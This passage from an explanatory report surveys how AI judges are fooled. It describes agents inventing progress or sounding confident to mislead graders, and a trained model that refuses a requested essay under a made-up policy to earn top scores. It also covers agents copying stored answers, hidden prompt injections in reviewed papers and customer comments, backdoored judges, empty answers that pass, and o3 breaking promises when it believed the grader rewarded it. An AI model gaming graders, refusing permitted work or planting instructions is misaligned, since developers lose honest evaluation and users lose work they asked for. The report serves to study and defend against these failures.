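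All this rewriting took place after the runs had ended, so it doesn't show that agents mislead judges of their own accord. In a smaller experiment with live agents, the researchers ran two versions of a web agent on 50 tasks. They told one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Both completed about the same share of the tasks, but the judges, GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o, overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points. A company could cause the same problem by accident, for example by asking its agent to keep a positive tone with customers.

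### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is a warning. The researchers told the judges to base their verdicts on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. The table shows how much invented progress raised each judge's false-pass rate, in percentage points:

| Judge | False-pass rate before rewriting | Rise, ordinary prompt | Rise, with warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
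| o4-mini | 6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 42% | 36 | 32 |

The warning more than halved the effect for the two judges that were already hardest to mislead, but it barely helped Pixtral-12B. Scoring guides, which had the judge list the task's key requirements and then check the run against them, helped less consistently. Several judges still had rises of 10 points or more.

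Repeated votes worked better against a confident tone than against false claims. When the agent sounded confident, GPT-4o's false-pass rate rose by 23% with a majority of 4 votes and by 15% with a majority of 32. When the agent invented progress, the extra votes cut the rise only from 93% to 84%. (The 93% must be a relative rise, since a rise of 93 points from 29% would exceed 100%.) A majority vote can cancel out occasional errors, but not an error that the judge makes most of the time.

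Longer reasoning also helped. When the researchers let Claude Sonnet 4 reason for 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the rise caused by invented progress shrank from about 36% to 22%, and the rise caused by a confident tone shrank from 23% to 12%. Increasing the limit beyond 8,000 tokens brought less benefit.

Hiding the reasoning removes the false claims, but it also removes information that the judge needs. A web agent's action may be only a click on a numbered element, and the reasoning explains what that element was. Without the reasoning, the share of good runs that o4-mini passed fell by about 13 percentage points, and the judges' passes became hardly more trustworthy.

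Hiding the agent's reasoning may hurt judges' performance less in other settings. In Ghafouri's hospital experiment, judges that could read the record system's responses did just as well, on average, without the reasoning. The online shop could probably hide the reasoning when it asks a judge about refunds, because the payment tool's responses are plain text. Hiding it would do more harm where a screenshot is the only record of what happened.

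Hiding the reasoning from the judges, or strongly warning them against it, cut the share of reversed verdicts by up to 30% to 40%. But they also passed 10 to 20 fewer of every 100 good runs. The researchers conclude that these defences mostly make a judge stricter, not much better at telling real progress from invented progress.

### Newer judges still react to presentation

The nine judges in *Gaming the Judge* date from 2024 and 2025. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested three later models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, for a related weakness when choosing the better of two answers. Fake citations changed about 30% of each judge's verdicts, including those of Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed 58% to 91% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the emotion.

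GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 also checked whether the rewritten answers had kept their substance, and the results hardly changed when Subramanian counted only those that had. The judges' instructions put correctness first, so tone should rarely have decided the verdict, even though some people might reasonably prefer a calm answer to an angry one.

These judges compared short answers and had no record of actions to check them against. It is therefore unclear whether a 2026 model would still accept a claim about the check-in date when the record shows the agent clicked a different date.

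### Instructions hidden in the work

A judge receives its instructions and the work as one stream of text, and nothing forces it to treat the work purely as evidence. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions inside the work. Someone other than the agent can write these instructions. For example, a customer of the online shop could use an order's comment field to tell any automated reviewer to approve the refund. If the agent copies that order into its incident report, the comment reaches the judge.

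Some authors have hidden instructions to language models in manuscripts submitted for scientific peer review, for example in white text on a white background. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how well such instructions work on 12 models that reviewed 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences. They added a line that people see as a copyright notice but software reads as an instruction to be positive. Then they looked at the papers each model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the line.

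With the hidden instruction, Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 76% of these papers and gave 71% a score of 8 or more. GPT-5.4 raised its score for 9.5% and gave fewer than 2% a score of 8 or more. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant as GPT-5.4, raising its score for 9% to 13% of papers, depending on the conference. Some of these smaller rises may be ordinary variation between two reviews of the same paper.

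A single attack rate can be misleading, however. The same instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's score for 96% of the low-scoring papers from one conference in 2022, but for only 26% of those from another in 2025. On one set of papers, Gemini 3 Flash raised 91% of the scores when the instruction came at the end and 73% when it came at the beginning. Changing the instruction's wording had a larger effect than changing its position, and repeating it made no consistent difference.

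Older judges were often easy to manipulate. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded 25% to 46% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and up to 74% of the time against an open model. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) selected 45 works on judges and security from the 863 they searched. Eight of the 45 describe attacks on judges, and all eight used judges from 2025 or earlier.

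According to this survey, automatic search produced much stronger attacks than people did by hand. JudgeDeceiver, a method from 2024, adjusts the planted text until an open model gives the desired verdict. It succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on average against four open judges, while the best handwritten instructions reached about 40%. Text tuned on a small open model also worked against GPT-4 79% of the time, so an attacker didn't need access to the judge they wanted to fool. Filters for detecting the planted text missed at least 40% of it.

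Other work in the survey shows that a judge's resistance depends heavily on the set-up around the model. Rewording the judge's prompt could shift its resistance by up to 40 percentage points. A commercial judging platform from Alibaba withstood the usual attacks, but a combination of tuned text and long irrelevant padding raised its average scores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

### Planted instructions and current judges

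Current large models resist simple planted instructions much better. Subramanian took pairs of answers, added a note to the evaluator to the worse one, and told every judge to ignore any claims about grading inside the answers. The table shows how often the note turned a correct verdict into a wrong one:

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
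| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 77.3% |
| 14 decision models | 0% to 49% |

Decision models answer fixed questions with probabilities and write no text, which makes them attractive as cheap judges. Five of the 14 decision models resisted the note about as well as the large models did. For the other nine, the note reversed at least 16% of correct verdicts. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons was again a poor guide to resistance, since Mercury-Decide was among the five most accurate models but had the worst result.

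The note backfired with Haiku 5.5, whose accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, presumably because it treated the note as evidence against the answer that contained it. That helps when the worse answer contains the note, as in this test. But the shop's agent might write a correct report that quotes a customer's planted note, and a judge that reacts the same way could fail the report because of the quote. Subramanian did not test this case.

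The low rates may also understate the risk for judges of agents. Subramanian's notes were simple and lacked the tuning to a particular judge that made JudgeDeceiver so effective. The judges also compared two answers instead of scoring one. Earlier work covered in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues found that judges were easier to fool when they scored a single text, because a planted phrase then has no competing text. The newer results are less clear, since most of the vulnerable decision models became more resistant when they answered a checklist of questions about each answer separately.

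### Answers with nothing in them

In 2025, a team from Tencent and three universities was training a model to solve problems. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the known correct answer, and the model received a reward whenever the judge classified the two as matching. During one run, the responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving the problems and was writing only stock phrases for introducing a solution, but the judge kept accepting them.

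With the right answer in front of it, this judge only had to notice that the response contained none. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, then tested ten such responses on a range of judges, using questions from five collections in mathematics and general reasoning. Four of the responses consisted of a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were stock openings. All ten were wrong for every question. The table gives the false-pass rate averaged over all the responses and collections, and the rate for the worst combination:

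| Judge | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 58% |
| o1 | 6% | 37% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 3% |

Larger judges were not harder to fool. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted fairly few empty answers and agreed well with people, while those with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted far more empty answers. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its agreement with people on ordinary answers was barely better than chance.

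One possible explanation is that a capable judge solves the problem itself, finds that its own result matches the reference answer, and passes the response without checking it closely. Al Masoud and colleagues present this as the root cause, but Zhao and colleagues offer only a preliminary hypothesis. A judge that doesn't see the question can't solve it, and the results of hiding the question support the explanation for mathematics. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-pass rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on harder problems. On one collection of general reasoning questions, however, it fell only from 62% to 50%, so something else must also be involved. Hiding the question is also impractical when the judge needs it to understand the answer.

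Combining written reasoning with a vote of five had no consistent effect. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. Banning a list of phrases would not be enough either, because an automatic search for phrases with similar meanings found new ones that worked.

### The retrained judge

Zhao and colleagues had more success with retraining. They had a model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it wrong. These sentences usually restate what the question asks for without making progress. The team added these examples to 160,000 ordinary judging examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new examples, so the judge had learned to reject empty answers in general.

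Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on only those 160,000 examples, had already reduced the average false-pass rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the new examples reduced it to 0.1% and lowered the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. The retrained judge was no harsher on real answers, since it agreed with people about as often as the earlier one did.

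Training a judge doesn't always make it harder to fool. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven open judges on 471 mathematics problems, using 14 types of response that contain no solution. One judge was a small DeepSeek model trained further to check answers. It was more accurate than the original model on ordinary answers (98% against 93%), but it accepted a lone symbol as the answer to 63% of the problems, compared with 13% for the original.

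Two of the seven judges were nearly immune. The tiny xVerify-0.5B, a model built for checking answers, accepted each of the 14 response types on at most 0.4% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B, a general model from 2026, accepted essentially one of them. Even one can matter when a model trains against the judge, because the model may find and repeat it. Lyu and colleagues tested no commercial judges, so their results don't show whether the successors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 still accept empty answers.

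### Judges trained to favour someone

An attacker who can tamper with a judge's training data can create a weakness called a backdoor, a hidden rule that the judge learns from that data. The judge behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word or an unusual sentence structure, and then does what the attacker wants.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) built backdoors into judges that score answers from 1 to 5. They put a trigger into some of each judge's training examples and made sure those examples had the top score. They also trained the model being judged to include the trigger in everything it wrote. The judge then gave that model's answers high scores regardless of their quality.

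The damage depended on how much the attacker controlled:

- An attacker who can only publish text on the web, and hope that it ends up in the training data, can attach the trigger to writing that is likely to earn a high score. This raised the attacker's scores by 20%.
- A dishonest annotator can also choose the scores attached to the examples, but not which examples the developer will use.
- An attacker who controls the whole training process can publish a finished judge for others to download. In this case, the attacker's average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9.

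Tampering with 1% of the training data was enough to triple the attacker's score. The method also worked on models used for other tasks. After Tong and colleagues tampered with 10% of the training data, a safety filter let through more than 80% of the toxic requests that contained the trigger, and a model that ranks documents put the attacker's document first 97% of the time.

Testing a judge on known cases would probably not reveal a backdoor. None of the shop's 200 old incident reports would contain the trigger, so a tampered judge's false-pass rate on them would look normal.

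Tong and colleagues found that model merging removed the backdoor almost completely. They averaged the weights of two judges, one trained to score single answers and one trained to compare pairs, and the merged judge could still do both. But this defence requires access to the weights, which users of a judge hosted by a provider don't have. They also can't inspect its training data, so they have to rely on the provider to keep tampered examples out.

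An attacker can get access to the scoring guide more easily than to the training data. In a 2026 study covered by Al Masoud and colleagues, the attacker could only edit the guide's wording. An automatic search found edits that barely changed the judge's results on a standard test but lowered its accuracy on other material, by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. A model trained on the judge's verdicts picks up the same bias. Careful readers might not notice the edits, because independent evaluators rated the altered guides as better written than the originals.

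## What happens when a system is optimised for the judge's approval?

A search that keeps whatever scores best can find a judge's weaknesses even when nobody is trying to exploit them. The model that stopped solving problems and wrote only stock openings learned to do so in ordinary training, because its judge kept accepting them.

Developers can optimise for a judge's approval by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, by repeatedly rewriting an agent's prompt and keeping the versions that score better, or by training the model with the judge's score as the reward. In each case, a judge that is accurate enough to grade work can still be a poor target for optimisation.

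### Choosing one report out of five

Suppose the online shop's agent writes five reports on the same incident, and the shop publishes the one that its judge scores highest. Engineers later rate all five from 0 to 10:

| Report | True quality | Judge's error | Judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| E | 4 | +4 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 0 | 6 |

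The judge's errors cancel out, so its average score is exactly right, and it would be adequate for estimating the average quality of the agent's reports. But the shop publishes report E, the worst of the five. A report chosen at random would have had an expected quality of 6.

Selection doesn't always do this much damage. If the judge's errors are random and unrelated to quality, the highest-scoring report is still better than average, though not by as much as its score suggests. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the case where quality and error both follow bell curves. If quality has a standard deviation of s and error a standard deviation of e, the winner's score exceeds the average by

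κ√(s² + e²),

where κ depends on the number of candidates (about 1.03 for 4 and 1.77 for 16). A fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real, and the rest is error. With 16 candidates and s = e = 1, the winner leads by 2.5 points, of which 1.25 are real. If quality varies only half as much as the error does, the lead is 2.0 points and only 0.4 are real.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that one of them will be confident and wrong, and a judge that overrates confident reports may choose it.

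A judge's overall agreement with people can hide this problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers, the best with a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice among them is random, and the chosen answer's expected quality is about 0.74. The judge's scores could still correlate well with quality across the whole dataset if the judge does well on easier prompts.

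*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking a verified run over four to seven flawed ones than over just one. Some of that drop is expected, because each additional flawed run gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. A judge that ranks the verified run above each flawed one 90% of the time would rank it above all of five flawed runs only 59% of the time, if its errors were independent.

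### Inflated scores without a judge

Repeated selection inflates scores even when ordinary code does the grading. Hu and Tang had Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school arithmetic. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test questions that stayed the same every round.

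With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 other questions; with 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposals were real improvements, depending on the model and task, so many of the apparent improvements were due to luck.

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts. With 16 test questions, GEPA's scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on question classification, but the real gain was 19.2. On sorting bank customers' queries, the scores implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. A judge's own mistakes would add further error.

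### Failures in Wahi's prompt-improvement loops

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such loops in production. One model rewrites an agent's instructions, the software runs the revised agent on a set of test cases, and it keeps the revision if the pass rate does not fall. Wahi used ten test suites, nine for legal and commercial documents and one for code quality, and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Four of them produced misleadingly good results:

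| Apparent improvement | What had happened | Where the fault lay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The agent used the judge's preferred vocabulary | Judge |
| Average rating error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | The optimiser deleted the scoring guide, and software filled in the ratings | Code that reads the verdicts |
| Agreement with the labels rose | The optimiser deleted correct tax rules | Wrong reference label |
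| Score of 100% instead of 68.1% | Agents copied stored answers | Access to the answers |

In the first case, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with standard text full of those terms. Wahi says the agent became no better at finding defects, but gives no accuracy figures for this case. The two scores, 23.1% and 80.0%, probably cover different numbers of cases, because none of the suite sizes could produce both.

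Judges also made mistakes that an optimiser could exploit. One code library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, but the judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. A service that never released the memory it used got 4 for robustness from the judge and 1 from a human expert. Wahi argues that a consistently lenient judge is easier to exploit than one that makes random mistakes.

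The second failure occurred in a loop meant to improve a judge of code quality. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The software couldn't read the judge's resulting output, so it recorded a 3 for every rating. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings, on average, than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the loop selected the broken prompt. Only a human audit caught the error. If the software had recorded a 0 for each unreadable verdict, as Microsoft's grader does after failed calls, the loop would have rejected the prompt.

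In the third case, a program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels marked a clause as acceptable whenever a particular string was missing, so it labelled an agreement compliant even though the mandatory tax clauses had been left out. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. Even a perfect judge would have made the same mistake if it had trusted the label. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

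In the fourth, agents could open files left over from earlier test runs, which contained the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract cases, while the same agent scored 32 without its tools or those files. Across six suites, scores were 100% in the exposed runs and 35.3% to 88.9% in clean ones. Wahi discovered the copying because the agents had passed an impossible case, whose expected answer mistakenly treated a full stop as a fatal violation.

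A better judge could have prevented only the first of these four failures. The others required changes to the software, the labels or the agents' access to files.

Wahi's catalogue is a single-author field report. Most of the suites had fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one family. The systems are internal, so other researchers can't reproduce the results. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but developers can't use it to estimate how often.

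### How training finds a judge's errors

Many developers train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The model can learn to write answers that the judge overrates without planning to deceive the judge, as long as it writes such answers by chance often enough for the rewards to take effect.

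Lyu and colleagues used this to predict which type of empty answer a small model would exploit first. They calculated each type's exposure, the number of times per training step that the judge would reward it:

exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of answers per step (256 in their runs), p is the share of the model's answers that are of this type, and f is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose the judge accepts one type 90% of the time, but the model writes it in only 1% of its answers. Its exposure is 2.3. A second type that the judge accepts 60% of the time and the model writes in 3% of its answers has an exposure of 4.6, so it should take hold first.

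The prediction was right in all 12 main runs in which the model exploited the judge. The type that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs. Testing the judge alone therefore doesn't show which weakness will matter, because that also depends on what the model tends to write.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. GRPO measures each reward against the others in its group, so an accepted answer counts for more when the judge rejects more of the others. If the judge accepts one of eight answers, it gets a training weight of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of eight, each gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, an empty answer may be the only one the judge accepts, and it would then get the larger weight.

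Lyu and colleagues had to plant the empty answers in an earlier stage of training because the model almost never wrote them by itself. Without the planted answers, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. Longer training or a different model could give another result.

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge, which let them reproduce reward hacking reliably and identify when it began.

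The damage from optimising for a judge's approval is easiest to measure when the right answers are known. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained on school arithmetic with a small Qwen2.5 model as its judge. The scores the judge gave rose sharply, but the model's accuracy peaked early. The model had started adding many brackets and HTML tags to its answers.

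### Training with reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before it gives a score is harder to exploit. The tests used general requests that have no single correct answer, such as writing an essay.

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models, on its scores. Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. Others also learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and wrote their own before scoring. The team then used each small judge to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the gold-standard judge scored these models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

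Before this training began, the two kinds of small judge agreed with the gold-standard judge almost equally well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the largest ordinary judge scored 87.8, and the two main reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 89.3.

They affected the trained models very differently. Models trained with ordinary judges reached the top score from those judges, but their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell. Larger ordinary judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Giving an ordinary judge a scoring guide that the gold-standard judge had written for each request didn't prevent it either.

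Models trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the gold-standard judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Based on these scores alone, the reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem.

When Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers by the trained Llama-3.1-8B model, they found the same trick in all of them. For example, when a user asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, the model refused, invented a policy that banned such essays and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold-standard judge accepted the invented policy and gave the answer a 9. Several changes to the judge's prompt, including rules aimed at this trick, did not stop it from making this mistake.

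The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This ranked the trained model, a small one from 2024, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Another version, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, used similar tricks and scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, almost as high as o3.

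The reasoning judges led to answers that deceived the gold-standard judge too, probably because these judges had learned its weaknesses along with its reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without access to that reasoning had the same effect as ordinary judges, and the models they trained got high ratings only from the judges that had trained them. A second judge is therefore a poor check if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

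The study has no human ratings, so it can't show how much useful work the models could still do. The other two models trained in the study did worse on Arena-Hard. Both large judges that the trick fooled date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool this way.

### Weak judges and incomplete scoring guides

Even a judge that applies its scoring guide correctly can reward the wrong thing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's errors from gaps in the guide. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own scoring guide in the form of a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. A panel of three frontier models checked both judges' verdicts.

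Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly accepted as met. They counted an acceptance as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong acceptances rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

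Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Training made these mistakes more common without changing their relative proportions.

The model trained with the strong judge also did better on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors. It improved until the end of the run, while the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model with each of five judges and likewise found that the choice of judge alone made a substantial difference.

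But the panel's preference depended on its instructions when Mahmoud and colleagues had it compare the original medical model with the one trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about 1 point higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.9 points lower for accuracy and 2.9 points lower for conciseness.

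The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in the scoring guides went to things an answer should include, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9% went to avoiding errors and other faults. A model could therefore raise its score by adding more material, even if some of it was wrong. This explanation rests on a correlation, since the researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced guides. If the online shop's guide only lists what an incident report must mention, training on it could produce long reports that cover every listed item but get the cause wrong.

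### Does a model learn to please graders in general?

A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpful work, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims to help its user.

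To separate the two, the researchers gave models false beliefs about what the grader rewards. One copy of a model trained on invented documents according to which OpenAI's code grader rewards single quotation marks and users prefer double ones. Another copy trained on documents that reversed these preferences. The measure is

gap = R₁ − R₂,

where R₁ is how often the first copy uses single quotation marks and R₂ is how often the second one does. Always following the grader gives a gap of 1, always following users gives −1, and ignoring both gives 0.

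Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the result doesn't come from later versions following every stated preference more closely.

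Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
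| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A judge known to reward honesty could therefore have scored the late version higher. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

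The same measure rose in models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from 33 to 86 percentage points, although the invented documents never mentioned that kind of cheating. For Kimi K2.5, it grew only from 2 to 15 points.

These results come from one training run of a model that OpenAI released in 2025, and most of the tests were short coding tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others. The documents also described an automated code grader, so the study doesn't show that training with a model-based judge in particular causes reward-seeking.

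### Evidence of real gains

Training on a judge's verdicts can also make a model better at its task. The most convincing evidence comes from tests that don't rely on the training judge. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on a judge's scores for how well it followed instructions, using about seven criteria per prompt. On IFEval, where ordinary code checks whether a model has followed its instructions, the trained model did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of instruction.

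*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used a scoring guide based on experts' ratings to train a model that rewrites search queries. The trained model scored 74.0 on a measure of search quality, compared with 67.9 for a model given only a few examples in its prompt. Judges not used in the training also rated the resulting answers higher.

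Limiting how training responds to the reward can preserve more of the gain. In the arithmetic experiment in *Gradient Regularization*, a penalty on steep changes in the reward prevented most of the exploitation and raised true accuracy. Training with a weaker judge and the penalty also matched the results of training with a stronger judge and no penalty.

Wahi reports a real gain as well, but the evidence for it is weaker. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 cases that the optimiser could use and by 10.5 points on 19 that it never saw. The second gain is two more passes, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one. The unseen cases help rule out the possibility that the agent's new instructions were merely fitted to the test cases. But the same kind of judge scored both groups, so the instructions may have become better at gaining the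 judge's approval.

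## Does adding a critic or more judges help?

A developer whose judge makes too many mistakes can add a critic, a model that checks the work for faults and reports them to the judge. The developer can also combine the verdicts of several judges. The extra calls are worth making only if an added model detects something that the original judge would have missed.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

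The idea of a critic goes back to 2018, when Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge pick the winner. They hoped that a judge who can't check a whole answer could still check the one point in dispute. In early experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped much less when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

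*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder case, where the judge sees everything. In the baseline, called consultancy, a stronger model answers a task and then defends its answer to a weaker judge. Debate adds a second copy of the stronger model as a critic, which reads the answer, says whether it agrees, and gives reasons. The judge then rules the answer right or wrong. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

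They measured the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for giving the same verdict every time. Each of the two verdicts gets its own score,

F1 = 2H / (2H + A + M),

where H is the number of times the judge gave that verdict correctly, A is the number of times it gave it wrongly, and M is the number of times it should have given it and didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. For the online shop's 200 old incident reports, F1 is 0.92 for passes and 0.70 for fails, so macro-F1 is 0.81. A judge that passed every report would have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

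The table shows how many points of macro-F1 the critic added to the baseline (on a scale of 100). The false-pass rates are calculated from the published error counts:

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 | False-pass rate, defence only | False-pass rate, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 70% | 47% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 49% | 22% |
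| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 61% | 33% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 42% | 42% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |

The critic clearly helped three pairs and made no detectable difference to the other two, where the experiment could have missed a gain of up to 3 to 5 points. In the three pairs it helped, the judges still passed between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers. When Gemini 3 Flash passed an answer, it was right 77% of the time after a one-sided defence and 88% after a debate.

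Part of the gain from adding a critic comes from offsetting the harm done by a one-sided defence. Opus 4.5 passed 40% of the wrong answers when it read only the answer, and 70% after hearing the defence. Compared with the answer alone, adding the critic's first message slightly raised the share of wrong answers it passed, to 49%, but cut the share of right answers it failed from 35% to 1%.

### When did the critic help?

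In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability alone can't explain why only three pairs improved. Elasky and colleagues found two other differences.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from the critic's input.

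The judges also used the criticism differently. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the successful pairs, the judges checked in at least 91% of the debates. The gpt-oss-20B judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in 16% to 31% with one, where it tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Qwen3-4B's rate of checking also dropped, but by less.

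The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's plainer account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, advises developers to measure both conditions on a small labelled sample before paying for debates.

### An objection that the judge tested

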